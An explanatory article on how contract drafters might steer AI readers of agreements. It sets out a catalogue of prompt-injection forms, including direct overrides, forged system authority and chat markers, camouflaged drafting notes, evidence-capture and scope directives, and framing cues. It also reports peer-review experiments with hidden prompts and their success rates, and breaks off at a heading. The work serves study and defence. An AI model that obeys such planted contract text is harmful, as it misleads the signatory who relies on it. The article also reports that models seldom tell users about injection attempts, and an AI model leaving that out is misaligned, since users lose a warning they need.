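# Strategic drafting and hidden instructions aimed at AI interpreters of agreements

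## Who uses AI to read agreements, and why would a drafter write for it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting one likely word after another. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, people have used such models to summarise contracts, look for risky clauses and, in a few court cases, help work out what a disputed term means. An "AI reader" is any language model doing this work for a party, a court or an arbitrator.

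The "drafter" is the party that writes the agreement or controls its standard form, such as an insurer, a landlord or a software company. The "weaker signatory" accepts that text with little power to change it or to check how anyone will read it. Lawyers have always drafted with some future reader in mind. If that reader is a language model, the drafter gains new options, such as inserting text that would influence the model but not a person, choosing ordinary words to suit how the model tends to interpret them, and trying to control which model reads the contract. Direct evidence from contracts is scarce, so much of what researchers know about these tactics comes from other legal texts or other fields.

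### Four kinds of AI reader

Companies use AI review tools to check drafts from the other side. The software lists unusual clauses, compares versions and proposes edits. *Contractual Deepfakes* (Mik, 2026), a sceptical paper by a contract scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, cites Icertis, which sells contract-management software, and Cohere, which builds language models, among the firms making large claims for AI in legal work. Such marketing shows that the tools are on sale, but is weak evidence of how many companies rely on the output without a lawyer checking it. David Hoffman, a contract scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, said on an episode of the podcast AI and the Future of Law, *How AI Is Changing Contract Law with Dave Hoffman*, that he expects models to be better than lawyers, or at least cheaper, at comparing tracked changes across many documents. He also reported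 that transactional lawyers worry about losing that work.

Consumers can paste terms of service into a chatbot and ask what they are agreeing to. Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher proposed in 2022 that language models could act as "smart readers" of consumer contracts. Hoffman used Anthropic's Claude in a similar way, to visit law journals' websites, download their policies on authors' use of AI (which he treats as contract terms) and summarise them. He did so as a contracts professor who wanted a dataset, and he doubts that ordinary consumers will form views about terms such as class-action waivers in enough detail to instruct an agent, or that they will hand the decision over entirely. Agents that operate a computer for their user can already book travel and order food. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* that such agents often miss dangers on the screen,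 though their tests did not involve reading contract terms.

At least one judge is on the public record as having used AI to interpret legal text. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge on the Eleventh Circuit, wrote a separate opinion in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. His clerk asked ChatGPT, which answered that it could, and Google's Bard agreed. The court decided the case on another ground, so the models' answers did not affect the outcome. Newsom tried the method again that year in *United States v. Deleon*, on a phrase in the federal sentencing guidelines. When the hosts of AI and the Future of Law asked Hoffman which judges had adopted the practice, he named only Newsom. He said other judges mostly wanted a better search engine for records that run to hundreds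 of thousands of pages. A 2023 survey by the National Judicial College found that about a quarter of judges had used ChatGPT, but that figure is three years old and covers use for any purpose.

An AI arbitrator would go further and decide the dispute. Much of the writing on AI arbitrators still consists of proposals and demonstrations. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, has fed whole case files to Claude and asked it for judicial opinions, and a group of legal-technology entrepreneurs titled a working paper *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*. Actual use has begun in a narrow field. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association opened an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties submit on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the result.

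These readers matter to a drafter at different times. A review tool or a consumer's assistant is used before signing, when a misleading summary can deprive the signer of the chance to refuse. A judge's aid or an AI arbitrator is used years later, when there is a dispute and the text can no longer change.

### Generative interpretation

*Generative Interpretation* (Arbel and Hoffman 2024) makes the fullest case for using models at that later stage, and its name for the method has stuck. Arbel and Hoffman start from the view that interpreting a contract is already a form of prediction, because a court tries to estimate what the parties would have said, at the time of signing, about a question they probably never discussed. Courts do this with dictionaries and old maxims, or with expensive testimony from people who now have a financial stake in the answer. A model trained on an enormous body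 of text, they argue, can estimate ordinary meaning more cheaply and can take in the whole contract at once. They want judges to use it as an aid and still make the decision themselves.

One of their case studies concerns the divorce of Jennie and Mark Famiglio. Under their prenuptial agreement, Mark owed Jennie a sum that grew with the length of the marriage, counted in full years "at the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed." Jennie filed after seven years, never served the petition on Mark, and later dropped it. After ten years she filed again. Seven years of marriage entitled her to $2.7 million and ten years to $4.2 million, so the sum depended on whether "a Petition" meant the first petition or the second. Each side thought the clause was clearly in its favour. A Florida appeals court sided with Mark, reasoning that if a golf course tells players to stop when "a" thunderstorm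 approaches, everyone takes that to mean the first one.

Arbel and Hoffman gave GPT-4 the agreement and asked which date would count if someone filed, withdrew and filed again some years later. The answer supported Jennie. They also asked another OpenAI model, davinci-003, which let them see the probability of each possible next word. Once the answer had begun with "The", the model gave "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%. They treat this as evidence of what the clause means if the parties used English in its most common sense, but allow that facts about this particular deal could point the other way.

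### The missing ground truth

According to the law professors Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), the 94.72% measures how likely one word is to come next in one half-written sentence. Somebody still has to show that this corresponds to how English speakers would understand the clause. They call this the epistemic gap, and compare it to finding the temperature of the sun by surveying people who buy breakfast cereal, since even a flawless survey would reveal only what those people believe.

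Researchers normally close such a gap by checking the instrument against known correct answers, but contract interpretation doesn't supply any. Nobody can observe what the Famiglios had in mind at the time, and asking them now is useless because each has a stake in the answer. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that they have no ground truth and must settle for a best guess. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that this makes the argument circular, because if the model's output *is* the best guess, nothing is left to check it against, and calling it accurate adds no information.

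Treating past judgments as the correct answers does not solve the problem. Unikowsky found that Claude reached the same result as the US Supreme Court in 27 of 37 cases, a 73% rate of agreement. He also wrote that he often found Claude's analysis more persuasive than the Court's. He is then no longer using the Court's decisions as the standard, so the 73% does not measure accuracy.

Surveys look more promising. The legal scholars Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared ChatGPT's answers with an earlier survey of 2,800 English speakers about the meaning of statutory terms. Three of the four ways they queried the model produced results that differed significantly from the survey. Their study used an old model and covered only statutes. Hoffman told AI and the Future of Law that he is now running a similar comparison of how models and people fill gaps in contracts. This could give a usable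 benchmark for consumer forms, where the people surveyed resemble the people who signed. It would help much less with a negotiated deal between two companies, whose shared understanding may be peculiar to them.

Hoffman usually answers critics by asking what the alternative is, since judges pick among dictionaries without explaining why and no one has validated dictionaries either. This defence of models has some force in an honest dispute, but it is weaker where one party is trying to manipulate the result. A language model's answer depends on the surrounding text, which the drafter wrote, whereas a dictionary gives the same entry for "flood" whatever else the insurer has put in the policy.

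The lack of ground truth also makes a distorted reading harder to recognise. When Grimmelmann and colleagues repeated the Famiglio test on a later OpenAI model, it favoured "first" over "second" by more than two to one, and no answer key shows which model was right. Similarly, a signatory who suspects manipulation cannot prove that a reading is wrong just by pointing to the right one. She can still run the contract through the model with and without the suspicious sentence and see whether the answer changes. This test doesn't require her to know what the contract truly means, but she must already suspect a particular sentence.

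### One stream of tokens

Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks a chatbot whether it contains hidden fees. The software takes the operator's standing instructions, the tenant's question and the text of the lease, joins them end to end, and converts the whole thing into tokens (words or fragments of words, represented as numbers). The model then generates its answer one token at a time. Mik gives the rule in its general form: the model draws each word *wₙ* from the probability

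P(*wₙ* | *w₁* … *wₙ₋₁*),

that is, the probability of the next word given all the words before it. Write *r₁* … *rⱼ* for the tokens of the tenant's request and *c₁* … *cₘ* for the tokens of the lease. Leaving the operator's instructions aside, the first token of the answer comes from

P(*a₁* | *r₁* … *rⱼ*, *c₁* … *cₘ*).

The tenant wrote the *r*'s and the landlord wrote the *c*'s, but the formula has no term for authorship, so both are just part of the preceding text.

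The model uses a mechanism called attention to adjust its representation of each word according to the words around it. Arbel and Hoffman give the example of a baseball player who "swung the bat", where the player and the verb together make clear that the bat is not an animal. Attention also lets the model apply a definition on page 2 to a clause on page 30, which makes it useful for reading agreements. But it can also let a sentence on page 30 that looks like a request affect how the model answers the tenant's actual request.

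Developers try to keep the user's message separate from attached documents by putting special markers around each and training the model to follow the message and treat the documents as material to examine. But the markers are tokens in the same stream as the text. Training can make the model very likely to follow the distinction, but does not guarantee that it will. Ordinary language models lack the separate channels available in conventional software, where a programmer can send a command to a database through one channel and a customer's name through another, so the database never runs the name as a command, whatever the customer typed.

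A human lawyer reviewing a lease knows, without having to think about it, that the landlord's side wrote it. If she found a sentence telling reviewers what to conclude, she would ignore it and probably trust the rest of the document less. A model has to infer who wrote the text from its position, markers and content, and it can get the inference wrong.

### Why this is different from writing for a judge

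A drafter who writes for a human judge is mostly guessing how she will read the agreement. Years may pass before a dispute, nobody knows which judge will hear it, and no judge will let a company test many versions of an exclusion clause on her in advance. If a lawyer did consult her beforehand, it would cause a scandal, and she would remember the clause when the case reached her.

Anyone with an account can put a clause to a commercial model, change a word, and ask again. A drafter could adapt the method Arbel and Hoffman used to study *Trident Center*, a case about whether borrowers could repay a $56 million loan early. They gave the promissory note to three models and asked many times how plausible the borrowers' reading was. The average answer was about 41 on a scale from 0 (wrong) to 100 (correct). They did this decades after the parties signed, but a lender's lawyer could do it the week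 before signing, reword a sentence, check whether the score drops, and keep the version that scores lowest. The borrower would see only the final text, with no sign that there had been other versions.

The second difference is that AI readers are more likely to make the same mistakes. If a hundred signatories each have their own lawyer, the lawyers will read the agreement somewhat differently, and one may catch a misleading clause that another misses. If the signatories all rely on the same few models, a clause that misleads one assistant will tend to mislead many. Switching to another company's model may help less than one would hope. When Grimmelmann and colleagues turned the Famiglio question into a multiple-choice one, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet both chose option A more than 90% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there. Those models are old, and newer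 ones may not share that bias, but the result shows that two vendors' models can agree because of a common bias rather than anything in the contract. Arbel and Hoffman consider it an advantage of the method that more capable models tend to converge on meaning. If they do, a drafter has fewer distinct readers to test against.

Testing is worth most to a party that drafts often. If a company spends $5,000 testing variants of a limitation clause and then uses the form a million times, the testing costs half a cent per contract. A customer deciding on a $200 subscription will not spend even an hour on the same exercise. The company also sees which complaints and disputes follow and can revise the form accordingly, while the customer encounters the form once and may never read it. Mik notes that parties often sign documents they have not read, and that the law will generally treat the document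 as their agreement anyway. The AI reader's summary may be the only reading that takes place before such a customer is bound.

Arbel and Hoffman expect the opposite effect on bargaining power. They argue that cheap, predictable interpretation helps ordinary people predict what a court would decide, makes opportunistic breach less profitable, and so reduces the advantage of frequent litigants. They may be right about contracts that nobody has tuned. But a drafter also needs predictability to tune a contract, and acts before the other party does. A better counterweight may be a consumer organisation or review-tool maker that reads the same forms repeatedly on the signatories' side and could spread the cost of testing as the drafter does.

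Changes in AI models also limit how well this kind of drafting works. OpenAI has withdrawn davinci-003, and its successor gave the opposite answer on the Famiglio clause. Wording tuned to this year's models is most likely to work in a review done this year. By the time a dispute reaches a court or an arbitrator, the model interpreting the contract may be one the drafter never tested, unless the contract specifies which model to use.

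### Three routes, and two rules that stand in the way

A drafter can put instructions for an AI reader in the document. Computer scientists call this prompt injection, meaning text that a model treats as an instruction although it comes from neither the user nor the operator. In a contract, it might be a sentence about what an automated reviewer should report or leave out, and it can be visible on the page or hidden in the file.

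A drafter can also influence an AI reader with visible wording that contains no instructions. For instance, a remark that a clause reflects normal market practice may have no legal effect but still make a model less likely to flag the clause. Such remarks are harder to police than instructions because they also appear in contracts drafted in good faith.

A drafter can also influence the reading without changing the text, by naming a particular model in the contract, controlling how someone puts the question to it, or sending disputes to a forum that uses a suitable system. Parties may have good reasons to name a model. Hoffman mentions a short, informal agreement that designates a model as its "compiler", to generate the missing term whenever a dispute comes up. But when one side writes the form, that side also chooses the model.

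Arbel and Hoffman foresaw versions of all of these in 2024. They warned that parties would fight over prompts and models, that models might be open to injected instructions, and that small changes in wording might alter a model's interpretation, with no known general solution. They suggested that courts could check results across several models and prompts, and work from cleaned-up copies of the contract.

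Contract law already has tools against drafters who exploit their control of the text. The best known is *contra proferentem* (Latin for "against the one who puts it forward"), under which a court reads an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. If an insurer writes an exclusion with two reasonable meanings, the court adopts the one that favours the policyholder. Related rules, called clear-statement rules, allow certain harsh or surprising effects only if the contract states them plainly. Many American courts, for example, will not let a business escape liability for its own negligence through vague general language.

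Both rules depend on someone first deciding how clear the text is. After Hurricane Katrina, insurers refused claims under an exclusion for "flood", and policyholders argued that the word did not clearly cover water released by negligently built levees. *Contra proferentem* would have helped the policyholders if the federal appeals court had found the word ambiguous, but the court found it unambiguous and they lost. Arbel and Hoffman later used ten models to measure how closely the exclusion clause was associated with various natural and man-made causes of flooding. They took the result as support for the court, but added that judges must still choose how much clarity is enough. If judges come to rely on such measurements, an insurer would have a reason to try to write clauses that score as clear but remain just as doubtful to the person who signs.

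## Can an instruction placed in a contract change what an AI reader reports?

A drafter can try to influence an AI reader with a "review directive", a sentence that tells an automated reader what to report, omit or cite. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, catalogued the forms a directive could take in a contract and tested whether software can spot them, but they did not measure how often a directive works. Other researchers have measured that for academic papers and student essays, and found that planted instructions raised the marks a great deal on some models and hardly at all on others.

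### Hidden text and plain sight

Drafters can hide a directive or leave it visible, and that choice is separate from how they word it. They can hide it in a PDF's text layer, which is the text that software can extract, by using white text on a white background or a tiny font that people won't see. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adds zero-width characters to these methods. A drafter could also put the directive in the file's metadata, such as its title field, but it reaches the model only if the review software passes it on.

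White text usually reaches the model. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, gives the example of a sentence that is invisible on the page but models process like any other text in the PDF. When Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, asked GPT-4o whether a paper ended with a hidden instruction, it answered yes. They expect hidden text to fail against software that reads the letters from an image of each page, though such software makes mistakes and loses figures. Software that extracts the text layer could skip white text on a white background, but they warn that an author might get round this with a very faint colour.

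Hiding an instruction in a contract may not be worth the trouble. The typical agreement in the two collections that Heimann and colleagues used runs to more than 6,000 tokens, so a fifty-word instruction would be about 1% of it. A customer who skips the boilerplate will miss the instruction even if it is printed in black. If someone does find it, the drafter can explain a visible clause much more easily than one in white text.

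Contracts are also full of legitimate instructions about how to read them, such as that headings don't affect interpretation, that the schedule prevails over the main text, or that the singular includes the plural. An AI reader has to follow these to get the contract right, so its developer can't train it to ignore every instruction in the document. Anyone reading a contract has to decide which instructions count, unlike a peer reviewer, who can safely disregard any instruction that a paper's author addresses to reviewers.

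### What each directive asks for

Heimann and colleagues, who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, built their directives around one question a customer might ask its software, which is whether a contract contains a service-level commitment. Such a commitment is a measurable promise, such as 99.9% uptime or a reply to support requests within four hours. The correct answer is "true" if the contract sets a measurable target and "false" if the vendor promises only good service in general. They chose this question partly because one clause usually determines the answer, and partly because measurable targets and general promises are similar enough that a false statement about them needn't look absurd.

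Suppose a small firm is about to sign a vendor's cloud-software agreement. A schedule on page 20 promises 99.9% uptime and a refund whenever the vendor misses it. The vendor would save money if the customer never learned about the refund, although most vendors would rather advertise it. The motive for hiding a term is more obvious in the other question Heimann and colleagues used, whether the contract puts a duty of confidentiality on the reviewing side. The same templates fit both questions.

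The crudest directive is a direct override, in which the drafter orders the model to disregard its instructions and either answer "false" or give no answer and say that it could not review the document. Any lawyer who read this in a contract would know what it was for.

A drafter can also imitate the software around the model. In what Heimann and colleagues call forged system authority, the planted line looks like a message from an earlier stage of the review, stating that the service-level question was already answered "false" and that further analysis is disabled. Another version forges the markers that separate the document from the user's request. The fake marker appears to end the document, so the text after it looks like an instruction from the operator. This can work because the real markers are also only tokens. A drafter would find it hard to give an innocent explanation for either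 forgery, because a contract has no legitimate reason to contain such text.

Drafting-note camouflage is easier to deny. Lawyers leave each other notes in square brackets during a negotiation and sometimes forget to delete them. The planted note states that the parties dealt with service levels in separate correspondence and that automated tools should record "false". If the customer's lawyer objects, the vendor can apologise and say the note was left in by mistake. Heimann and colleagues point out that a note like this could get into a contract without any attacker.

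The drafter can instead write the instruction as a clause in which the parties "agree" that any AI system reviewing the contract will record that it contains no service-level commitments, or will treat it as silent on the subject. Heimann and colleagues think this is the form a counterparty would use. A vendor could defend it as another interpretation clause and point out that the customer signed it.

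With evidence capture, the drafter controls what may support an answer but leaves the answer itself open, by naming one section as the only permitted source for any summary of service levels. If that section contains a vague promise of reasonable efforts, the model can answer "false", quote the section accurately, and omit the schedule on page 20. Checking the quotation against the contract would not expose the problem, and the clause looks much like an ordinary cross-reference.

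A drafter can use a scope directive to declare the service-level provisions out of scope for any review or summary and tell the AI reader to leave them out. The resulting summary may contain no false statements. To catch the omission, the customer would have to notice that a subject was missing, but people ask for a summary because they don't already know which subjects should be there.

Heimann and colleagues separately categorize what they call scope claims, in which the drafter asserts that the question is settled or outside the review, without instructing anyone. One of their examples states that lawyers for both sides have reviewed the service-level terms and confirmed that there are none. Another places the terms in a side letter and excludes them from the agreement for purposes of review. The drafter hopes the model will defer to the assertion instead of checking. Heimann and colleagues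 expect a sophisticated counterparty to choose this approach, which makes sense because the claim may well be true. Side letters exist and lawyers do approve clauses, and neither the customer nor its software can tell from the contract alone whether the claim is true.

Unlike a hidden instruction in a paper under peer review, which is not part of the research, a clause that both parties sign is part of the agreement. If the clause confirms that the agreement contains no service-level commitments, it contradicts the schedule. An AI reader that answers "false" has been misled by the vendor, but it has also given weight to words that the customer accepted. It would be more useful to report both passages and say that they conflict.

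Addressing a machine is also not suspicious in itself. As a control, Heimann and colleagues wrote a harmless clause asking any AI reviewer to include the agreement's effective date in its answers. The clause has the same grammar as the contract-language directive, but it gives the customer an extra accurate fact and takes nothing away. Someone screening contracts therefore has to consider how a sentence would change the answer, because its form and addressee aren't enough to show whether it is harmful.

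### Detection is a different question from success

Heimann and colleagues tested screening tools by inserting their templates into 60 contracts from each of two collections and recording whether the tools flagged the altered contracts. Off-the-shelf classifiers did poorly, but general language models prompted for the task did much better. Heimann and colleagues did not compare an AI reader's answers to the service-level question with and without the planted sentence, so they report no success rate for it.

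A directive that gets past every screening tool may still have no effect on the model that reads the contract, and a clumsy override that most tools catch can still work well on a customer who has no screening tool. Heimann and colleagues also exclude hidden text and plain false statements that contain no instructions, so their detection results don't cover everything a drafter might try.

The missing experiment would be inexpensive. One of the two collections, 510 contracts that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, is public, and Heimann and colleagues have released their templates. Researchers would ask several models the same question about each contract before and after inserting the instruction, and count how often the answer changes. They should count "false", "no determination" and silent omissions separately, because a model that resists one may not resist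 the others.

### Hidden instructions in papers under AI review

The most closely related measurements come from academic peer review, where some reviewers upload the paper to a chatbot and ask it to write the review. Collu and colleagues tested what happens when the paper's author has planted instructions in the file.

Collu and colleagues took 26 papers rejected by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and hid instructions in tiny white text at the top of the first page. Four researchers at European universities supplied the reviewing prompts, which ranged from 130 words to more than 1,000. Collu and colleagues then submitted every paper by hand to GPT-4o, ten times with each prompt. This produced 1,040 reviews of the papers without hidden text and another 1,040 for each hidden instruction.

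Two of the instructions aimed at a better rating. In one, the hidden text posed as the user, stating a preference for acceptance and asking for the highest possible scores. In the other, it cast the model as a conference reviewer who wanted to accept the paper. Collu and colleagues repeated the test on two other models, with only two of the papers. These are the average ratings out of 10:

| Model | Papers | Clean | Stated preference | Favourable role |
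|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 |

GPT-4o was already giving rejected papers nearly 8 out of 10, so its scores could rise by only about two points, and the stated preference produced nine-tenths of that. The rise was larger on o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, which had started lower. Collu and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons at more length may also attend more closely to the planted text, but with two papers this is only a guess.

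Collu and colleagues also tested instructions that changed the content of the review, which is closer to what a contract drafter might want. One instruction was to mention a mathematical theorem unrelated to the paper under review. GPT-4o complied in 35% of reviews overall, but in 3% for one paper without much theory and 80% for a heavily theoretical one, where the theorem looked less out of place. Putting the instruction on every page instead of only the first raised compliance from 5% to 80% on one paper and from 65% to 88% on another. A drafter could exploit both effects, since a sentence about service levels fits naturally in a software agreement and boilerplate repeated in each schedule would not look unusual.

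Collu and colleagues also tried to stop models from writing a review at all, using hidden text written as if by a user in a personal crisis. This worked every time on GPT-4o and in 35% of attempts on Gemini. Dozens of versions failed on Claude Sonnet 4 before they found one that worked, and that one then succeeded in all 40 attempts. A company with a standard form contract could likewise keep testing versions until one worked.

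### Why the blunt commands failed

Collu and colleagues tested five cruder commands that others had found hidden in preprints (papers that authors post online before peer review), and none had a measurable effect on GPT-4o. In an earlier trial on two papers, they used one that told the model to ignore its instructions, write a positive review and leave out anything negative. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 on one paper and stayed at 8 on the other, and every review still listed weaknesses.

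They offer two explanations. The first is that the blunt commands contradicted the user, who had asked for weaknesses as well as strengths. A stated preference for acceptance reads as an addition to the request, so the model can satisfy both. The second is that the blunt commands lacked the markers that chat software uses to show where a user's message begins. Collu and colleagues had put imitations of these markers in front of their own instructions.

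This second difference means the effect can't be attributed to the wording alone. When Collu and colleagues removed the markers from an instruction to use Cyrillic letters in the review, its success rate fell from 90% to zero on one paper and from 95% to 5% on the other. The fake crisis mostly kept working without them. Neither test included the stated preference, so it is unclear how much of the jump to 9.79 came from its polite phrasing. Markers aren't always necessary, since another team's 155-word instruction raised the ratings without them, though by less.

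Imitation chat markers use the same technique as the forged document markers in Heimann and colleagues' catalogue. The largest effects in the table therefore come from the least deniable kind of hidden text, and they are poor evidence of how a visible clause in ordinary contract language would affect an AI reader.

If the explanation about conflict is right, though, it suggests that the directives that deserve the most attention are those that don't contradict the customer's question. An order to answer "false" contradicts the question when a customer asks whether there is an uptime commitment, but an instruction to cite only section 4 does not. Neither does a request to leave a topic out when the customer has asked for a general summary. I expect these to work more often than a direct override, but that is only a prediction until someone tests it on contracts.

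Other peer-review experiments had mixed results. Keuper found simple injections highly effective, so the failure of the five commands on GPT-4o does not generalize. Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini on 1,441 papers, with a prompt that demanded a critical attitude and supplied reference papers to anchor each rating. Even with this prompt, instructions aimed at particular fields of the review form changed the ratings and the listed weaknesses, while general instructions to be positive had only minor effects. Contract-review software often fills in a form too, with fields such as "does the contract have a service-level commitment?"

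An instruction's effect can also depend on its language. Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025), in *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, planted equivalent instructions in about 500 accepted papers. The English, Japanese and Chinese versions changed scores and decisions, while the Arabic version hardly did. Cross-border contracts are often written in two languages, and a signatory who reads only one could miss a directive printed visibly in the other.

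### Newer models resist the simplest attacks

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) reports about 40,000 grading trials on newer models. The trials used 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers, with a demand for full marks planted at the beginning, middle or end. The demand was either one sentence or a long paragraph claiming authority over all earlier instructions.

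On average, scores from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 rose by 2.6 percentage points, or about a quarter of a mark on the ten-point scale. Scores from the small, older GPT-4o mini rose by nearly 20 points. Gemini 3 Pro was the exception among the stronger models, as the long paragraph raised its scores by more than 10 points when placed at the beginning or middle of the longer papers. Many contracts are long, and a customer on a free or cheap service may well get a small model, so the 2.6-point average won't apply to everyone.

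Wanjura and colleagues tested only simple, unoptimised demands that openly tried to override the grader's instructions. The equivalent in a contract is the direct override, which a drafter worried about getting caught would avoid anyway. Their results are good evidence that the crudest attack has become much less effective against the strongest models, but we can't infer much from them about evidence capture or a scope claim.

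Contract review also differs from essay grading in a way that may favour the signatory. Nothing in an essay flatly contradicts a mark of ten, but if a contract promises 99.9% uptime on page 20, a model that answers "false" when asked about that promise has to contradict a specific sentence in front of it. This protects the signatory much less when the drafter only wants the model to leave the sentence out of its report.

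Even when the models resisted, they hardly ever told the user about the attempt. Wanjura and colleagues found that the stronger models explicitly mentioned the injection in 1.4% of trials, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0.1%. A human lawyer who found such an instruction would call the client at once. A customer whose AI reader silently ignores the instruction gets a correct summary but doesn't learn that the vendor tried to deceive her, and may sign without looking further.

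### How often people plant instructions

Counts of hidden instructions are small so far and come from academic publishing. In July 2025, reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 preprints with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. Lin (2025) counts 18 in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. Collu and colleagues note that Lin searched for phrases such as "positive review", so the search would have missed instructions that were worded differently or had disguised letters. The real total could be much higher. One author planned to withdraw their paper, but another defended the hidden text as a legitimate test of whether reviewers were following the rules.

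Organisers of ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, have since used the same technique against reviewers by putting hidden prompts in every submission. Shah, one of the organisers, told The Transmitter in *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* that the prompts identified hundreds of reviewers who had broken the rules by using AI. Hidden text thus changes AI output outside the laboratory too, on whatever chatbots people use. The success rate is unknown because nobody knows how many other reviewers used AI without being caught.

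None of this gives a rate for contracts. Heimann and colleagues report few documented cases of prompt injection against contract-review tools in real use, and they planted every directive in their own tests. The incentives also differ. A hidden prompt in a paper only has to work until the review is submitted, whereas both parties may keep a signed contract for years and bring it to court in a dispute, with the directive still in it. That should deter a drafter from using white text or a direct override, but much less from making a scope claim, which the drafter can defend as a statement of fact.

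## Can ordinary visible wording tilt an AI's reading?

A drafter can also try to influence an AI reader without hiding anything or giving an instruction. Suppose a software vendor limits its liability to three months' fees, and the customer asks a review tool whether the clause is unusual. The vendor might have added a remark that such limits are normal in the industry, or a recital (a background statement at the start of a contract) that both parties are experienced businesses with their own lawyers. It might also have cited a respected legal text or made the clause longer than necessary. A "framing cue" is visible wording like this that has no legal effect but shifts a model's judgment. Unlike a scope claim, it still leaves the model to assess the clause.

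If the cue works, the customer hears the vendor's opinion from her own assistant. When the assistant describes the limit as "in line with market practice," she can't tell whether that reflects what the model learned from thousands of other contracts or repeats the vendor's sentence. She would probably discount the claim if she read it in the vendor's draft, but she has less reason to when it comes from a tool she chose.

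### Contractual steganography

Robert Nogacki, who runs the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec, calls the deliberate use of such wording "contractual steganography". He coined the term in December 2025 and revised the argument in *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026). Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. In a contract everyone can see the words, but Nogacki thinks a lawyer will skim a phrase about accepted practice to get to the substance, while a model will treat it as information about the clause.

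Nogacki's hypothesis covers sentences that suggest how to regard a clause, as well as plainer signals such as citations and claims of consensus. For the suggestions, he relies on Collu and colleagues' finding that a stated preference raised GPT-4o's ratings of academic papers when blunt commands did not. He acknowledges that their experiment differs from a contract, because they hid their sentence and put imitation chat markers in front of it, whereas a sentence printed in a contract is visible and has no such markers. Nobody has tested the idea on contracts in a controlled experiment, and Nogacki writes that "it remains my hypothesis".

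He has also withdrawn part of his original explanation, the claim that each reassuring phrase mathematically takes attention away from the words that signal risk. For any one token, a model's attention weights do add up to a fixed total, so extra words can take a share of it. But the model computes these weights separately for every token and in many parallel units, and a smaller share for one word does not show which way the final answer will move. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether framing cues affect a model's reading.

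### Misleading authority in legal texts

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, tested how models respond to unreliable legal documents. They generated 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one piece of EU legislation affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Each model answered from memory, then with the correct documents, and then with altered ones. The alterations changed dates, scope or the relationship between provisions, or added tangential material that suggested a wrong interpretation. None stated the wrong answer outright, and the prompt allowed the models to discount anything that looked misleading. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the seven models:

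| Model | From memory | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |

Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%. Three of these models scored below that, which means the altered documents were steering them towards particular wrong answers. A contract drafter might not need to alter much. GPT-OSS 20B got 88.4% right with the correct documents, but 35.7% when only a fifth of the context was altered.

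These numbers probably overstate what a framing cue could do. A false effective date is a factual error, and a model with no other source may have no good way to reject it. Only the tangential material resembles a remark about market practice, and the percentages combine every kind of alteration. The experiment shows that models rely heavily on text that looks authoritative, even when they are allowed to question it.

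Chehak Malhotra and Aviral Dawar came closer to testing framing itself in *AFL-Law* (2026). They gave models 100 cases from the Supreme Court of India and recorded their verdicts on a neutral version of each. They then tested two changes separately: adding a legally irrelevant expert opinion that favoured one side, and describing the case in language that favoured one side. The expert opinion changed 37% of verdicts for Grok 4-3 and 33% for Llama 4. The slanted language changed 71% of verdicts for GPT-5.4, 76% when that model used more reasoning effort, and all of them for another version of Grok.

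Some of these changes may have nothing to do with persuasion. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that models often reach different results on hard legal questions even when the facts and the law stay the same, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Judge Dread?*. *FramingQA* (2026), a benchmark covering law, medicine and finance, reports that models can answer correctly under one wording and wrongly under another with the same bias. A fair comparison would therefore include a neutral rewording, to show how many verdicts change without any persuasive wording. Random variation can't explain a model that changed its verdict in all 100 cases, but it could account for much of a 33% rate.

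*Framing Matters* (2026) tested a wider range of decisions with the facts held constant. Models changed 28.6% of their decisions on average when the narration expressed different values, covered a different period or described events more vividly. A drafter has less freedom than someone telling a whole story, but recitals let the drafter be the first to describe the deal.

Drafters can also add authority with citations. Nogacki's example is a limit on liability that cites section 205 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. Section 205 concerns good faith in performing and enforcing a contract, not limits on liability. A lawyer would know this or look it up. Nogacki also reports tests by Apurv Verma, in which 14 model configurations caught 93–100% of citations to cases that don't exist but, in court opinions, only 37–61% of citations that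 gave the wrong page of a real case. If models are better at checking that a source exists than at checking what it says, a drafter could cite a real source that doesn't support the clause instead of inventing one.

### Assertions and instructions

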